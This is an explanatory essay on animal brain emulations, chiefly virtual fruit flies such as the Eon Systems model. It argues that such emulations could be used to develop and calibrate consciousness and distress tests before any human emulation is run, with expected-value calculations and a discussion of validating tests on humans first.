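# Using low-stakes animal emulations to develop consciousness tests before human emulation

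## Animal brain emulations and consciousness tests as of 2026

A brain emulation is a computer model meant to reproduce a brain's internal causal dynamics at a chosen level of detail, not just its outward behaviour. Nobody has built a complete one for any animal. Researchers have come closest with the fruit fly, *Drosophila melanogaster*, and some expect mice and eventually humans to follow. A human emulation might have experiences and suffer, and there is no agreed way to tell. One proposal is to emulate simple animals first, while less is at stake, and use them to learn how to detect experience and distress.

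### What counts as an emulation

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) adopts the distinction between simulation and emulation that Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom drew in 2008. A simulation matches a system's outputs, given the same inputs and starting conditions, by any means, while an emulation does so by implementing the same internal causal dynamics. The report illustrates the difference with a language model trained on someone's diary. The model may write convincingly in the diarist's style, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it will most likely make one up. An emulation of the diarist's brain would retrieve the memory or report that there was none.

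Fidelity is how closely an emulation matches the original brain in structure, internal activity and behaviour. It comes in degrees and is separate from whether a model has the features required to be an emulation. Zanichelli and colleagues grade those features on several scales, including wiring accuracy, the share of neurons covered, the variety of cell types, the capacity to rewire with experience, and the chemical signals that change how whole circuits behave. They reserve "whole brain" for models with at least 90% of the animal's neurons.

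Two recent "digital twin" projects are simulations rather than emulations. Exin, a San Francisco start-up, connected Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 to a live mouse for three nights, as the Chinese technology outlet IT之家 reported in *Claude Opus 5接入活体小鼠脑电信号，三晚构建出数字孪生体* (2026). The AI system read the mouse's brain waves, muscle signals and movements and chose what to show and play to it. It predicted the mouse's response before each trial and afterwards corrected its model using the actual response. It ran 2,185 trials on the third night alone. Stanford University plans a comparable project for people. According to The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026), a team will train an AI model on about 14,000 hours of brain imaging from roughly 100 volunteers. Such models may predict brains well, but they do not copy a brain neuron by neuron, so they are poor subjects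 for testing whether a copied brain has experiences.

### How to build one

An emulation starts with a connectome, a map of the neurons in a nervous system and the connections between them. Technicians preserve a dead animal's brain, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and photograph each slice with an electron microscope. Software then traces every neuron through the stack of images, and people correct its mistakes. Schons estimates in *Building Brains on a Computer* that correction takes 20 to 30 minutes for a fruit fly neuron and 40 hours or more for a mouse neuron, although newer tracing software has cut this human work by a factor of about 80.

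A connectome lists which neurons connect and through how many synapses, the junctions where one neuron signals to the next. It leaves out how strong and how fast those signals are. The modeller therefore has to give every neuron a rule for when to fire, and most current fly models take theirs from a model of the fly brain that Philip Shiu and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2024. In it every neuron is an identical "leaky integrate-and-fire" unit: a single point that adds up its inputs, gradually loses charge, and sends out a spike when its voltage crosses a threshold. Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026), in *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, reuse the model unchanged and write it as

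$$\tau_m \frac{dv}{dt} = v_0 - v + g, \qquad \tau_s \frac{dg}{dt} = -g$$

where $v$ is the neuron's voltage, $v_0$ its resting value of −52 millivolts, and $g$ the input arriving from other neurons. The two time constants are 20 and 5 milliseconds. When $v$ passes −45 millivolts the neuron spikes, resets and ignores further input for 2.2 milliseconds. Its spike reaches each neighbour 1.8 milliseconds later and changes that neighbour's $g$ by 0.275 millivolts for every synapse between the two, upwards if the neuron is excitatory and downwards if it is inhibitory. Working the equations through for one volley of spikes, a resting neuron needs about 160 excitatory synapses to act on it at the same instant before it fires.

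Shiu and colleagues tuned only one of these numbers, 0.275, so that sugar would activate the motor neuron that extends the fly's proboscis, its feeding organ. They took the other values from earlier models and recordings. When they switched on the sugar-sensing neurons, activity spread through the network to the feeding neurons at rates that matched real flies reasonably well. Experiments on live flies later confirmed most of the model's predictions about which neurons drive feeding and grooming. These results are striking for such a crude model of a neuron, but most of the modelled brain stayed silent throughout, and the model cannot learn.

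Next the modeller connects the brain to a body, usually a simulated one, so that movement changes what the senses receive. Fly researchers mostly use NeuroMechFly, a physics model with 87 joints and a body shape taken from an X-ray scan of a real fly.

The last step is to check the emulation against recordings from living animals. No one has simultaneously recorded more than 90% of any animal's neurons at single-neuron resolution. Zanichelli and colleagues report that the best recordings cover about 80% of the brain in larval zebrafish and about half the nervous system in the worm *C. elegans*. These recordings last minutes or hours and use methods that are usually too slow to catch individual spikes. So for the fly, researchers can verify particular circuits in some detail but not the whole brain.

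### The Eon Systems fly

In March 2026 the San Francisco company Eon Systems released a video of a virtual fly that walks towards food, stops to groom dust off, walks on and eats. Its chief executive, Michael Andregg, appeared to confirm on X that the company had uploaded a fly, and the posts drew millions of views. The company's later technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), describes a more modest project in which a small team that included Shiu combined published parts.

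Eon's virtual fly connects the Shiu brain model, which has about 140,000 neurons and roughly 50 million synaptic connections, to the NeuroMechFly body model. The two exchange information every 15 milliseconds, an interval that Eon concedes may be too slow for some behaviours. When virtual dust builds up on the fly's antennae, for example, the software activates the touch-sensing neurons there, and the brain model computes how that activity spreads. The software then reads the firing of a few descending neurons, which carry commands from the brain towards the body, and switches on a grooming routine if the ones for grooming are active. The body moves for 15 milliseconds, its new position changes the sensory input, and the cycle repeats.

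Eon uses only a handful of the more than one thousand descending neurons in a real fly. Two pairs, DNa01 and DNa02, control steering, and another type, oDN1, sets walking speed. Feeding depends on a motor neuron called MN9. These cells adjust controllers that had already learned to imitate the movements of real flies, rather than moving the legs directly. Eon's engineers chose by hand how strongly each neuron would influence each controller. Eon compares the arrangement to predicting a car's path from its steering wheel, accelerator and brake without modelling the engine. The video also shows activity from a second published model, of the fly's visual system, which Eon calls "decorative" because it barely affects what the fly does.

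The Carboncopies Foundation, in *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded*, objected that a simulated body like NeuroMechFly hides the errors of the brain model attached to it. NeuroMechFly's controllers already produce walking and balance, so they can smooth a noisy or badly timed signal from the brain model into a step, and the fly still appears to walk. The foundation argued that a random number generator, or a model of some other animal's brain, could produce fly-like behaviour if connected to the same body. It also suspected that the virtual world was so simple that only one action made sense at each moment. It proposed instead to judge an emulation by correspondence, meaning whether its neurons fire in the same patterns and rhythms as a living fly's, including when the fly is doing nothing in particular.

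Bing Wen Brunton, a biologist at the University of Washington, and her colleagues had already connected a model of the *C. elegans* connectome to a simulated fly body and trained the combination to walk, as The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* recounts. *C. elegans* is a worm with about 300 neurons and no legs. The comparison with Eon's fly is not exact, because Brunton's team trained a network to translate worm signals into leg movements, while Eon says it set its translation by hand. Still, the experiment shows that a convincing walk is very weak evidence about the brain behind it.

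The criticism applies most strongly to the fly's walking. It applies less to the fly's switches between walking, grooming and eating, because the pathways behind those switches come from the Shiu model and have independent support from experiments on live animals. Shiu, Eon's head of engineering, told The Transmitter that it was fair to say the fly is not a full copy and that he might prefer to call it a digital twin or an embodied model.

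Eon lists more limitations than its critics do. The model's neurons have no internal structure, and the chemical each one releases is only inferred. Learning, hormones and internal states are largely missing, so the simulated fly's reactions don't change with hunger, fullness or tiredness. The model includes only a few senses and behaviours. Eon also says its results do not prove that wiring alone is enough to reproduce a fly's behaviour. For studying distress, the missing internal states are a bigger limitation than the borrowed walking movements.

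### Newer maps and models

Eon's map covered only the brain. Two maps published later in 2026 also include the ventral nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord. *Nature* published the first, from a female fly, on 8 June. According to The Transmitter's *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior, new ‘embodied’ connectome reveals*, it also identifies which muscles and organs the neurons serve. The Janelia research campus, Google and other partners published a map of a male fly on 3 September. *A connectomics milestone* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026) reports that this map contains more than 166,000 neurons and 125 million synaptic connections, and is the largest brain map so far by number of neurons. With maps of both sexes, researchers can begin to see how much two flies differ. The male map also prompted many hobbyist demonstrations.

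Including the nerve cord lets a model extend beyond the brain. In October, Minnick and colleagues ran the female map as a network of 172,433 units inside NeuroMechFly, with Shiu's settings and no training. Their virtual flies reached 95% of the odour sources in nine obstacle courses. When the researchers rewired the network at random, keeping each neuron's number of connections and their signs, the figure fell to 18%. To make the flies learn, they weakened certain synapses in the mushroom body, the fly's centre for learning about smells, whenever an odour coincided with a punishment signal that the researchers supplied. Before training, every fly went to the odour, and afterwards none of 20 did.

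The researchers report that in the network as mapped, the punishment signal had almost the same effect with or without an odour, because the relevant neurons fired all the time. The flies learned to associate the odour with punishment only after the team reduced one class of synapse to 15% of its mapped strength.

Muñoz Arias (2026), in *The cyborg fly*, rebuilt the experiment in November and traced the fly's steering to a hand-written rule that compares the odour on the left with the odour on the right. The 172,433-unit network contributes only one number, the balance between neurons that promote approach and neurons that promote avoidance, which determines whether the fly approaches or avoids the odour. Minnick and colleagues acknowledge that they have not shown that the connectome computes the turn.

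Muñoz Arias also ran both whole-nervous-system maps in simulated bodies and recorded what the wiring does unaided. Sugar triggered proboscis extension, the leg resisted when he pushed a joint, and in the male map an approaching disc activated the escape neurons on the correct side. To test how much this depended on the exact wiring, he shuffled the connections at several levels. Feeding still worked when he swapped partners within a cell type but failed when he shuffled more widely, which suggests that some behaviours tolerate a good deal of error in the map. Without engineered controllers, neither model could stand up, walk on six legs or fly stably. He labelled each controller a "stand-in" and made it possible to switch off, a practice that every group building such a fly could usefully copy.

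Work on other animals is further behind. BAAIWorm, a model of *C. elegans* in a simulated body, covers 136 of the worm's 302 neurons, according to *Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics* (2026). Januszewski and Jain describe a preliminary data release that combines the activity and wiring of the same larval zebrafish brain, which is the data an emulation builder would most want. Mouse models cover parts of the brain, such as 50,000 neurons from one column of the visual cortex. In 2024, a team at Fudan University in China ran a model with all 86 billion neurons of a human brain at 1/120th of natural speed. Schons points out that the team had to guess the wiring from an MRI scan a million times too coarse to show it.

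### Cost and time

A short summary published with *State of Brain Emulation 2025* gives one set of estimates, and Schons, who led the project, gives another in a personal forecast. The two sets come from overlapping groups of people, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

| Target | State of Brain Emulation Report | Schons |
|---|---|---|
| Under a million neurons (fly, larval fish) | low hundreds of millions of dollars; possible within the decade | about $100 million; three to eight years |
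| Mouse | $1 billion or more | about $1 billion; 2030s |
| Human | $10 billion or more; an international effort in about a decade or later | tens of billions of dollars; late 2040s |

Schons calls his figures for mice and humans optimistic and makes them conditional on success with a small brain. He says costs could be ten times higher, and that the mouse could take ten years longer and the human 20 to 50 years longer. He expects AI to greatly speed up parts of the work, but much of it is tissue handling, which is limited by the speed of chemical processes. He also expects the first emulations to be generic, because builders will have to pool data from many animals. A generic fly emulation would have no single original fly whose recordings it should match.

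Engineers already plan to emulate small animals first, for reasons unrelated to consciousness. Small brains are cheap to map, and researchers may soon be able to record nearly all of their neurons. Zanichelli and colleagues want to use them to find out which biological details an emulation needs. They doubt that recording every neuron in a mammal's brain will be feasible in the foreseeable future. Builders of a mouse or human emulation would therefore have to infer much of its activity from structure, and could directly check less of its accuracy than they could for a smaller brain.

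### Sentience, markers and tests

None of this work tries to establish whether an emulated fly feels anything. Zanichelli and colleagues exclude consciousness from their scope. *A Functional Preservation Score for Auditing Connectome Operations* (2026) proposes a measure of how much of a small network's function survives compression or transfer to a new substrate, and describes the score as functional, not as a claim about subjective experience. This caution is sensible because researchers with good enough recordings could settle how closely a model matches an animal, but even a perfect match would leave open whether the model has experiences.

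Sentience is the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad. Consciousness in the broad sense includes any experience, even a neutral one such as seeing a patch of grey. Most of the moral worry about emulations concerns sentience, because people can mistreat a being that can feel bad. A system can react to harm without being sentient. For example, the leg in Muñoz Arias's model pushes back when pushed, but few people would say it feels discomfort.

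Nobody can observe another being's experience directly, so researchers rely on markers, which are observable features of behaviour or neural activity that they take as evidence of experience or distress. An animal tending its own wound is one example. A consciousness test is a procedure for judging, from one or more markers, whether a system has experience. A distress monitor is used to judge whether a system already assumed to be sentient is in a bad state. A good consciousness test could be useless for monitoring distress, because it could correctly identify an emulated mouse as conscious without showing that the mouse is in agony.

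To know how far to trust a test, researchers have to measure how often it is right on cases whose answer they know or agree on. This is called calibration. Doctors calibrate a blood test by comparing its results with biopsies. For consciousness, the closest substitute for a biopsy is a consensus case, such as an awake, healthy adult human, who nearly everyone agrees is conscious. Researchers also need cases that are agreed to be unconscious, but these are less certain. They usually choose deep general anaesthesia, yet some patients report dreams after waking from anaesthesia.

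The arithmetic shows what goes missing outside these cases. If a test comes out positive, the odds that the subject is conscious should change as follows:

$$\text{odds after} = \text{odds before} \times \frac{\text{rate of positives among conscious subjects}}{\text{rate of positives among unconscious subjects}}$$

Suppose a consciousness test is positive for 95 of 100 awake adults and 5 of 100 deeply anaesthetised ones. A positive result then multiplies the odds that a subject is conscious by 19, which raises a starting probability of 50% to 95%, and one of 1% to about 16%. For a fly, researchers disagree widely about the starting probability, and the multiplier is unknown because the figure of 19 came from humans. Measuring it in flies would require one group known to be conscious and another known not to be, and no such groups exist. Testing more flies would show how consistent the test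 is, but not whether it is right.

Researchers can check a brain measurement in a human adult against the person's account of the experience, although such accounts can be wrong. Flies and mice can't give one, which makes it harder to test whether they are sentient. Emulating an animal adds a second uncertainty, because even if the animal is sentient, a computer running a copy of its brain might not be. Philosophers can disagree about this even when they agree that the copy is accurate in every detail.

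In September 2026, while hobbyists were playing with the male fly map, the neuroscientist Mineault (2026) assured readers in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* that virtual fly brains are not conscious. He is probably right about models this sparse, but his judgement rests on background knowledge. No one has a calibrated test that could confirm it or identify the first model for which it is false. A behavioural test would face a further problem with the flies of 2026, because it could easily measure the controllers and hand-written rules that programmers supplied instead of the emulated nervous system. Anyone who took the odour-seeking fly's turns for decisions of its nervous system would have made this mistake.

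## The case for testing on emulated animals first

The case for emulating simple animals before humans, the ordering argument, has five premises:

1. A human emulation might suffer without anyone detecting it.
2. Researchers can improve their tests by practising on emulations.
3. An emulation of a simple animal puts less at stake than a human one.
4. Some of what researchers learn from emulated animals transfers to emulated humans.
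5. The results arrive while people can still change their decisions about human emulation.

Anyone who accepts all five should want researchers to emulate simple animals, and test them, before anyone runs a human emulation.

### Where the argument comes from

No one appears to have published the argument in this complete form. Its parts come from several writers, most of whom had other aims.

In *Ethics of brain emulations* (2014), Sandberg calls the moral status of animal emulations uncertain and proposes judging their treatment by analogy with that of real animals. According to Taylor & Francis's summary of the paper, *Can software suffer?* (2014), he concludes that modellers urgently need to safeguard against suffering in software. He has also advised that scientists who don't know whether their simulations can suffer should get more information if possible, hedge their bets, and avoid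 actions they might regret. The advice to get more information favours testing, but avoiding regret could mean not creating the emulation at all.

Ars Technica's *If software looks like a brain and acts like a brain*, an article about Sandberg's paper, comes closer to the argument for testing on animals first. The writer gives compassion as one reason to worry about a software rat, even though people kill so many living ones, and adds that "we'll need the practice". The writer thinks human emulation is inevitable once researchers can emulate other mammals, and that the ethics will then be much more complicated. The writer means practice at treating emulations well, and Sandberg's comments in the article are also about treatment. Live Science's *Uploading the Mind* also predicts that scientists will emulate animals before humans, but doesn't recommend it.

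In *The case for emulating insect brains using anatomical "wiring diagrams"* (2018), Logan Collins, a researcher at the University of Colorado Boulder, recommends emulating insect brains as an intermediate goal on the way to emulating the human brain. He considers virtual insects achievable within 20 years. His reasons for starting with insects are mostly practical. He argues that insect emulations would help neuroscience, AI and robotics, and that a success would persuade funders that human emulation is not too radical to support.

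Collins discusses ethics only at the end. He writes that an accurate insect emulation may well have some form of consciousness, so it offers an "early opportunity to develop ethical guidelines" for emulated minds. He thinks such guidelines will be vital if anyone emulates a human, because people could too easily dismiss the emulation as non-human and use it in experiments that cause suffering. But he proposes no procedure for finding out whether an emulated insect feels anything.

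Jonathan Birch, a philosopher at the London School of Economics who works on sentience, supports animal emulation for another reason. He told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, that outlawing emulations would be a mistake because they could eventually replace research on living animals. He considers an emulated insect a possible candidate for sentience, though a less likely one than a living insect.

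Birch and Andrews (2024), in *To Understand AI Sentience, First Understand it in Animals*, defend a similar ordering, in which researchers study living animals before AI systems. One of their concerns is the "gaming problem": an AI system trained on human writing can reproduce the outward signs of feeling whether or not it feels anything. An animal emulation largely avoids this problem because nobody trains it on descriptions of pain. Evers, in *To understand sentience in AI first understand it in animals*, replied that Birch and Andrews had not adequately addressed the change from carbon to silicon.

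Evers's objection helps explain why researchers would use emulated animals when living ones are available. A living mouse differs from a human emulation in both species and material, while an emulated mouse differs only in species. By testing living and emulated mice side by side, researchers could examine one change at a time. But a marker that appears in both would not settle whether the emulated mouse has the experience.

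These writers support something weaker than the five premises. Collins and the Ars Technica writer want people to get used to treating emulations with care, but neither suggests using emulated animals to find out how often a test is right. *The Mousing Problem* (2026), a preprint, claims too much. Its abstract describes the Eon Systems fly as moving digital suffering "from philosophy to empirical measurement", but the fly lacks most of the internal states that distress would involve.

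### How well the premises hold up

A human emulation could plausibly suffer undetected, because living humans have. According to 80,000 Hours, surgeons performed major operations on infants without anaesthesia until the 1980s. In 1994, a medical task force declared that patients in a vegetative state could not feel pain. Kate Bainbridge's doctors believed she was in that state and saw no need for pain relief. She later recovered and wrote a harrowing account of what she had felt. Specialists who rechecked such diagnoses estimated that around 40% were wrong.

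A working human emulation could complain. The greater danger is that a damaged or half-finished emulation could not speak, or that developers would dismiss a working emulation's complaints as program output, as Collins feared. A trusted test would provide the only evidence about an emulation that cannot speak, and independent support for one that nobody believes.

Practice on virtual flies has already exposed one potential false marker of consciousness, the flies' turns towards odours, which Muñoz Arias traced within weeks to a hand-written rule rather than the emulated brain. Researchers can find errors like this by inspecting the code, so such practice is well suited to removing them. It cannot show how reliably the markers that do come from the emulated brain indicate consciousness, which is still unknown.

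The premises about stakes and transfer are the most disputed, and they are hard to satisfy together. A fly probably has the least to lose, but it also has the least in common with a human. Some human distress, such as dread of being switched off, may have no counterpart in a fly. A mouse has more in common with a human but also more to lose, so researchers who move from flies to mice for better evidence also risk doing more harm.

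Schons's forecasts leave roughly a decade between the first mouse emulation and the first human one, and longer after the first fly. That would be enough time for a serious programme of tests, but nobody has planned one, and Schons leaves ethics out of his roadmap. Engineers already intend to start with small animals, so to act on the ordering argument they would need to add tests on those animals and a commitment to hold back a human emulation until the results arrive.

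Evidence about simple animals has changed policy before. The British government drafted an animal welfare bill that covered only vertebrates, then commissioned a team led by Birch to review the evidence on octopuses, crabs and their relatives. The team assessed more than 300 studies against eight criteria and reported how confident it was on each. It recommended including these animals, though it did not claim to be certain that they were sentient. The government amended the bill, which became law in 2022. This precedent is encouraging, but ministers had asked for the review, and Birch thinks that accepting its recommendation was by then their easiest option. A company about to run the first human emulation would have much stronger reasons to ignore an unwelcome result.

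Birch also warns that policy moves more slowly than technology. His "run-ahead principle" is that policymakers should prepare for credible future systems as well as present ones. In the same interview, he said that an "OpenDrosophila", a software fruit fly, might already have existed if emulation had attracted more investment. Eon released its fly video less than two years later.

### What emulated subjects offer

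Scientists have looked for signs of pain in living animals for decades, so emulating an animal is worth the trouble only if it allows experiments that a living one does not.

The clearest gain is complete recording. A computer running an emulation must calculate the state of every neuron at every step, so researchers can save all of it. Schons puts the best optical recordings of living brains at about a million cells, each sampled around 20 times a second. Sampling every neuron in a mouse 200 times a second would mean 14 billion measurements a second, about 700 times as many. If researchers find no neural marker of distress in a living mouse, the marker may lie in neurons they didn't record. Recording every neuron in an emulation rules that out, though the marker might depend on something the builders left out, such as a stress hormone.

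Researchers can also repeat an experiment on an emulation exactly. To study how a mouse's brain responds to a burn, they can save the emulated mouse's state and run it forward once with the burn and once without, using the same random numbers, so that every difference between the two runs comes from the burn. With living mice, they can compare burned animals with unburned ones, which differ in many other ways, or test one mouse twice, but it may remember the first test.

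Because an emulation can be rerun exactly, researchers may overstate their evidence. A thousand runs of one saved mouse are still evidence about only one mouse, and a generic emulation doesn't correspond to any mouse that actually lived.

Repeated runs also take the least computation with the crudest models. Collins estimated that a fly brain would need about a billion operations a second with very simple neurons and about 1.2 × 10¹⁵ with detailed, branching ones. The larger number is probably too high, because he multiplied the rate of signals at all the synapses by the computation needed to simulate a whole neuron. The difference still matters, because Collins thought simple neurons were almost certainly too unrealistic for an emulation, and the best-known virtual flies of 2026 are built from them.

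An experimenter can damage an emulated brain and then restore it to exactly its earlier state, which no surgeon can do with a living one. Neuroscientists often learn what part of a brain does by damaging it and watching what the animal can no longer do. Birch calls this a "very crude method" and looks forward to far more precise interventions in an emulation. Collins describes switching virtual neurons on and off at any scale, from part of one cell to a whole population. Researchers can already control selected neurons in living flies with light, so for flies the main advantage of emulation is being able to control any neuron, in any combination, for any length of time.

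This kind of control would help researchers study distress because its signs appear together. A hurt mouse squeals, runs and later avoids the place where it was hurt. Researchers could silence circuits one at a time to learn which of these reactions disappear together and which are separate reflexes. They could also use this control to protect the animal. Sandberg suggested to Ars Technica that modellers might run "virtual painkillers" by leaving out the signals that correspond to pain, and that these could work much better than real drugs. A team studying distress couldn't use such a painkiller throughout, but it could use one to end each trial.

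Finally, researchers can scramble an emulation's wiring, which they can't do to a living brain. In an early example described by Collins, Huang and colleagues built a rough fly model with more than 20,000 neurons in 2019 and compared it with a randomly wired version. The model based on fly anatomy was less prone to runaway activity and produced more varied firing patterns. Later studies by Muñoz Arias and by Minnick and colleagues shuffled the wiring more carefully, preserving some features of the network while destroying others.

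Researchers should run any proposed consciousness test on both an intact fly emulation and one with scrambled wiring. If the scrambled fly scores as high as the intact one, the test is probably measuring something coarse, such as the number of neurons or the overall level of activity. If the scrambled fly scores lower, the result depends on the wiring, but this doesn't show that the test detects experience. Nobody knows that the scrambled fly is unconscious, and scrambling also destroys abilities that may involve no experience, such as the feeding response in Muñoz Arias's model.

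A human emulation would also be software, so researchers could record, repeat and interrupt it using the same methods. Skill with these methods seems the most likely thing to carry over from flies to humans, even if the markers do not.

### What a test would be worth

One way to work out how reliable a test must be to be worth using is to calculate the value of information, which is the expected gain from deciding after a test result instead of before it. The numbers below are illustrative, and nobody has measured them.

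Imagine a developer deciding whether to run a human emulation. There is a 20% chance that the emulation would be in severe distress, an outcome worth −100. A run without distress is worth 10, and not running is worth 0. The expected value of running is

$$0.8 \times 10 - 0.2 \times 100 = -12$$

so the developer should leave the emulation switched off.

Now suppose there is a test that catches 90% of emulations that would be in distress and passes 80% of those that would not. The developer runs only emulations that pass. Out of 100, the test would pass 64 of the 80 good ones and 2 of the 20 bad ones. The expected value of this policy, per emulation, is

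$$0.64 \times 10 - 0.02 \times 100 = 4.4$$

Without the test the developer would have got 0, so the test is worth 4.4. Its value comes from identifying emulations that are safe enough to run. Among those that pass, the chance of distress is 2 in 66, or about 3%.

This assumes that a test developed on animals works just as well on humans. Let $t$ be the probability that it does. If it does not, suppose that it passes 66% of emulations at random. A working test passes 66% overall as well, so the developer couldn't spot the failure by counting passes. Running a random 66% is worth 0.66 × −12, or −7.92, and the value of relying on the test becomes

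$$4.4t - 7.92(1-t) = 12.32t - 7.92$$

This is positive only if $t$ is greater than about 0.64, which is hard to meet. If a test has an independent 80% chance of still working after each of two changes, from living animals to emulated ones and from emulated animals to emulated humans, $t$ is 0.64 and the developer gains nothing by using it. The accuracy figures of 90% and 80% are also optimistic, because any test is difficult to calibrate on animals.

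The result changes if the developer has more to gain. When a good run is worth 30, running without a test is worth 0.8 × 30 − 20, or 4, and the developer would go ahead anyway. A test that transfers raises the value to 17.2. One that does not transfer lowers it to 2.64, because it blocks a third of the runs for no reason. The developer does better by following the test if

$$17.2t + 2.64(1-t) > 4$$

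which is true whenever $t$ is greater than about 0.09.

The two thresholds differ because the developer's estimate of the risk, which starts at 20%, has to move much further in one case than in the other. When a good run is worth 10, running makes sense only if the chance of distress is below 10/110, or about 9%. A pass has to cut the estimate by more than half, which a pass on a doubtful test can't do. When a good run is worth 30, the cut-off is 30/130, or about 23%, so a warning only has to raise the estimate by a little over three percentage points to stop the run. A test therefore has to be more reliable to justify a run that would otherwise not happen than to stop one that would otherwise go ahead.

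That is true of a developer who only slightly favours running. The table repeats the calculation for other gains, leaving the remaining numbers unchanged.

| Value of a good run | Best choice without a test | Value without a test | Value if the test transfers | Minimum $t$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Do not run | 0 | 1.2 | 0.90 |
| 10 | Do not run | 0 | 4.4 | 0.64 |
| 20 | Do not run | 0 | 10.8 | 0.20 |
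| 30 | Run | 4 | 17.2 | 0.09 |
| 50 | Run | 20 | 30 | 0.40 |
| 100 | Run | 60 | 62 | 0.91 |

An unreliable test is most useful to a developer who is close to undecided about running an emulation. A developer with very strong reasons to run it should ignore all but the most trustworthy warnings. Even a test that is certain to transfer from animals to humans raises this developer's expected value only from 60 to 62.

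The thresholds depend only on the ratio of gain to loss, so the bottom row also describes a developer who would gain 10 from a good run but counts only a tenth of the emulation's suffering. Better tests would hardly change that developer's behaviour. Test results matter only if whoever makes the decision gives the suffering something close to its full weight, which is a reason to involve someone other than the developer.

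How a test fails also matters. A test that doesn't transfer might pass nearly every human emulation, for instance because human distress takes a form that no fly or mouse shows. If it passed all of them, a developer with 10 to gain would need $t$ to exceed 0.73. A developer with 30 to gain would lose nothing by using the test, because it already planned to run every emulation. The calculation leaves out the risk that repeated meaningless passes would make either developer less watchful.

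Software is easy to copy, so a single test result might apply to many emulations. If it applied to a thousand, the gains and losses, including the harm from a mistaken pass, would be a thousand times larger, while the thresholds for $t$ would stay the same. The value of the test would also grow a thousandfold, but the cost of the animal research that produced it would not. This is probably the best reason to spend heavily on tests before the first human emulation.

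### Costs outside the calculation

The calculation leaves out the harm that developing and using the test could cause. Emulated animals might suffer while researchers develop it, and that harm counts against the test's value. The developer would also have to run a human emulation, at least briefly, to see how its brain behaves, so some distress could occur before the test detected it. Trials on emulated animals could help limit this distress by showing how short a run the test needs.

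*We probably shouldn't solve consciousness*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, warns that a device for detecting consciousness would probably require a thorough understanding of how consciousness works, and that the same understanding could help people build conscious computers. This might cause far more suffering than the device could prevent. The post accepts that parts of this argument are open to dispute. The weakest part is probably the claim that detecting consciousness requires understanding it, since people often learn to detect things long before they can explain them. For centuries, doctors used fever to recognise infections without knowing what caused either.

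But even a small risk of this kind would matter. If $t$ is 0.8 and a good run is worth 10, relying on the test is worth about 1.9. A 2% chance that the research led someone to run one additional emulation in severe distress would reduce the expected value by 2, enough to cancel the benefit.

Animal emulations could also speed up human emulation. Collins wanted virtual insects partly because he expected them to attract money and support for emulating humans. If he is right, building animal emulations to make human emulation safer would also leave less time to apply what researchers learn from them. This is a stronger objection to building more animal emulations than to testing those that already exist. Eon and many hobbyists are making virtual flies for their own reasons, and trying out a consciousness test on one of these flies would do little to bring human emulation sooner.

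## The case for validating tests on humans first

Nobody can check the result of a consciousness test run on a virtual fly. The main rival to the ordering argument is that researchers should first develop their tests on people who can say what they feel, measure how often each test is right, and only then try it on flies, mice or software. This view concerns the order of testing, so someone who accepts it can still want fly emulations to come before human ones. But the same reasoning can also support emulating a consenting human before certain animals.

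### Why start with people

*From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026), a framework for assessing AI consciousness, points out that researchers calibrate behavioural signs of consciousness in humans against what people report, and those in other animals by analogy with humans. An error in the human tests therefore carries over to the animal tests, where it is harder to find.

Work with unresponsive patients shows how much researchers can do when they start with humans. In the command-following test, doctors ask a patient who cannot move to imagine playing tennis and then to imagine walking through their home. Healthy people use different brain areas for the two tasks. If the patient's scan shows the same two patterns on request, the patient has probably understood and followed the instructions.

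The perturbational complexity index can be measured without the patient's cooperation. Researchers send a magnetic pulse into the brain, record the electrical response at the scalp, and measure how hard the recording is to compress. The patient passes if the response is as complex as that of people who are awake or dreaming. Negro and Mudrik report in *Testing for consciousness beyond consensus cases* that the index is very good at predicting which patients will regain consciousness, so even someone who rejects the theory that inspired it can trust it. Predicting recovery is different from detecting consciousness on the day of the test, but doctors can at least observe whether a patient recovers, and there is no comparable outcome to observe in a fly.

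A test that works in humans may not work in other subjects. Following a command is strong evidence of consciousness in a patient but very weak evidence in a chatbot. *A Cross-Entropy Audit (CEA) for Consciousness Tests* (2026) recounts what Browning and Veit call the extrapolation problem, which is that applying a human marker to another kind of subject requires extra assumptions. For animals, similarity to humans in structure, function and ancestry supports those assumptions, though less so for more distant species. An ordinary machine has none of these similarities. A human emulation would be an odd case because it would be much closer to a human in wiring and function than a fly is, but would have no living tissue.

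### The iterative natural kind strategy

To measure a test's accuracy, researchers seem to need to know already which subjects are conscious. *Tests for consciousness in humans and beyond* (Bayne, Seth and colleagues, 2024) discusses two ways around this before proposing its own. The first is to base a new test on one that people already accept. Doctors treat obeying a spoken command as a sign of consciousness, so they can also accept obedience that shows up only in a brain scan. But this works only for subjects on whom people already accept the original test. The second is to derive tests from a theory of consciousness. Researchers take at least 22 such theories seriously, most of them written with adult humans in mind, and checking any of them seems to require consciousness tests in the first place.

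Bayne and colleagues prefer to treat consciousness as a natural kind, a grouping that exists in nature and not just in human classification. Negro and Mudrik use gold as an example. Its yellowish colour and malleability occur together because every gold atom has 79 protons, and people could recognise gold by those properties long before they knew about protons. If consciousness is similar, its signs should also occur together because of something they share, and researchers can look for the pattern before they can explain it. The procedure, which Bayne and colleagues call the iterative natural kind strategy, goes as follows:

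1. Researchers collect many tests that look plausible, without demanding proof that any of them detects consciousness.
2. They run the tests on consensus cases, mainly healthy adults who can report their experiences, and place more trust in tests that agree with one another and with the reports.
3. They take these levels of trust as a starting point for a neighbouring population, such as sedated people, brain-injured patients, infants or closely related animals, and add tests that suit it.
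4. They see which tests agree there, then revise their trust in every test, including their trust in it for healthy adults.
5. They repeat the process with populations that are less and less like healthy adults.

Bayne and colleagues illustrate this with five imaginary tests. Tests 1 to 4 agree in healthy adults, and researchers add test 5 when they move on to three neighbouring populations. Tests 2 and 4 agree with each other in all three populations, while test 3 agrees with them in only one and test 5 in none. Researchers would then have reason to trust test 3 less than before, and to rely mainly on tests 2 and 4 with more unusual subjects.

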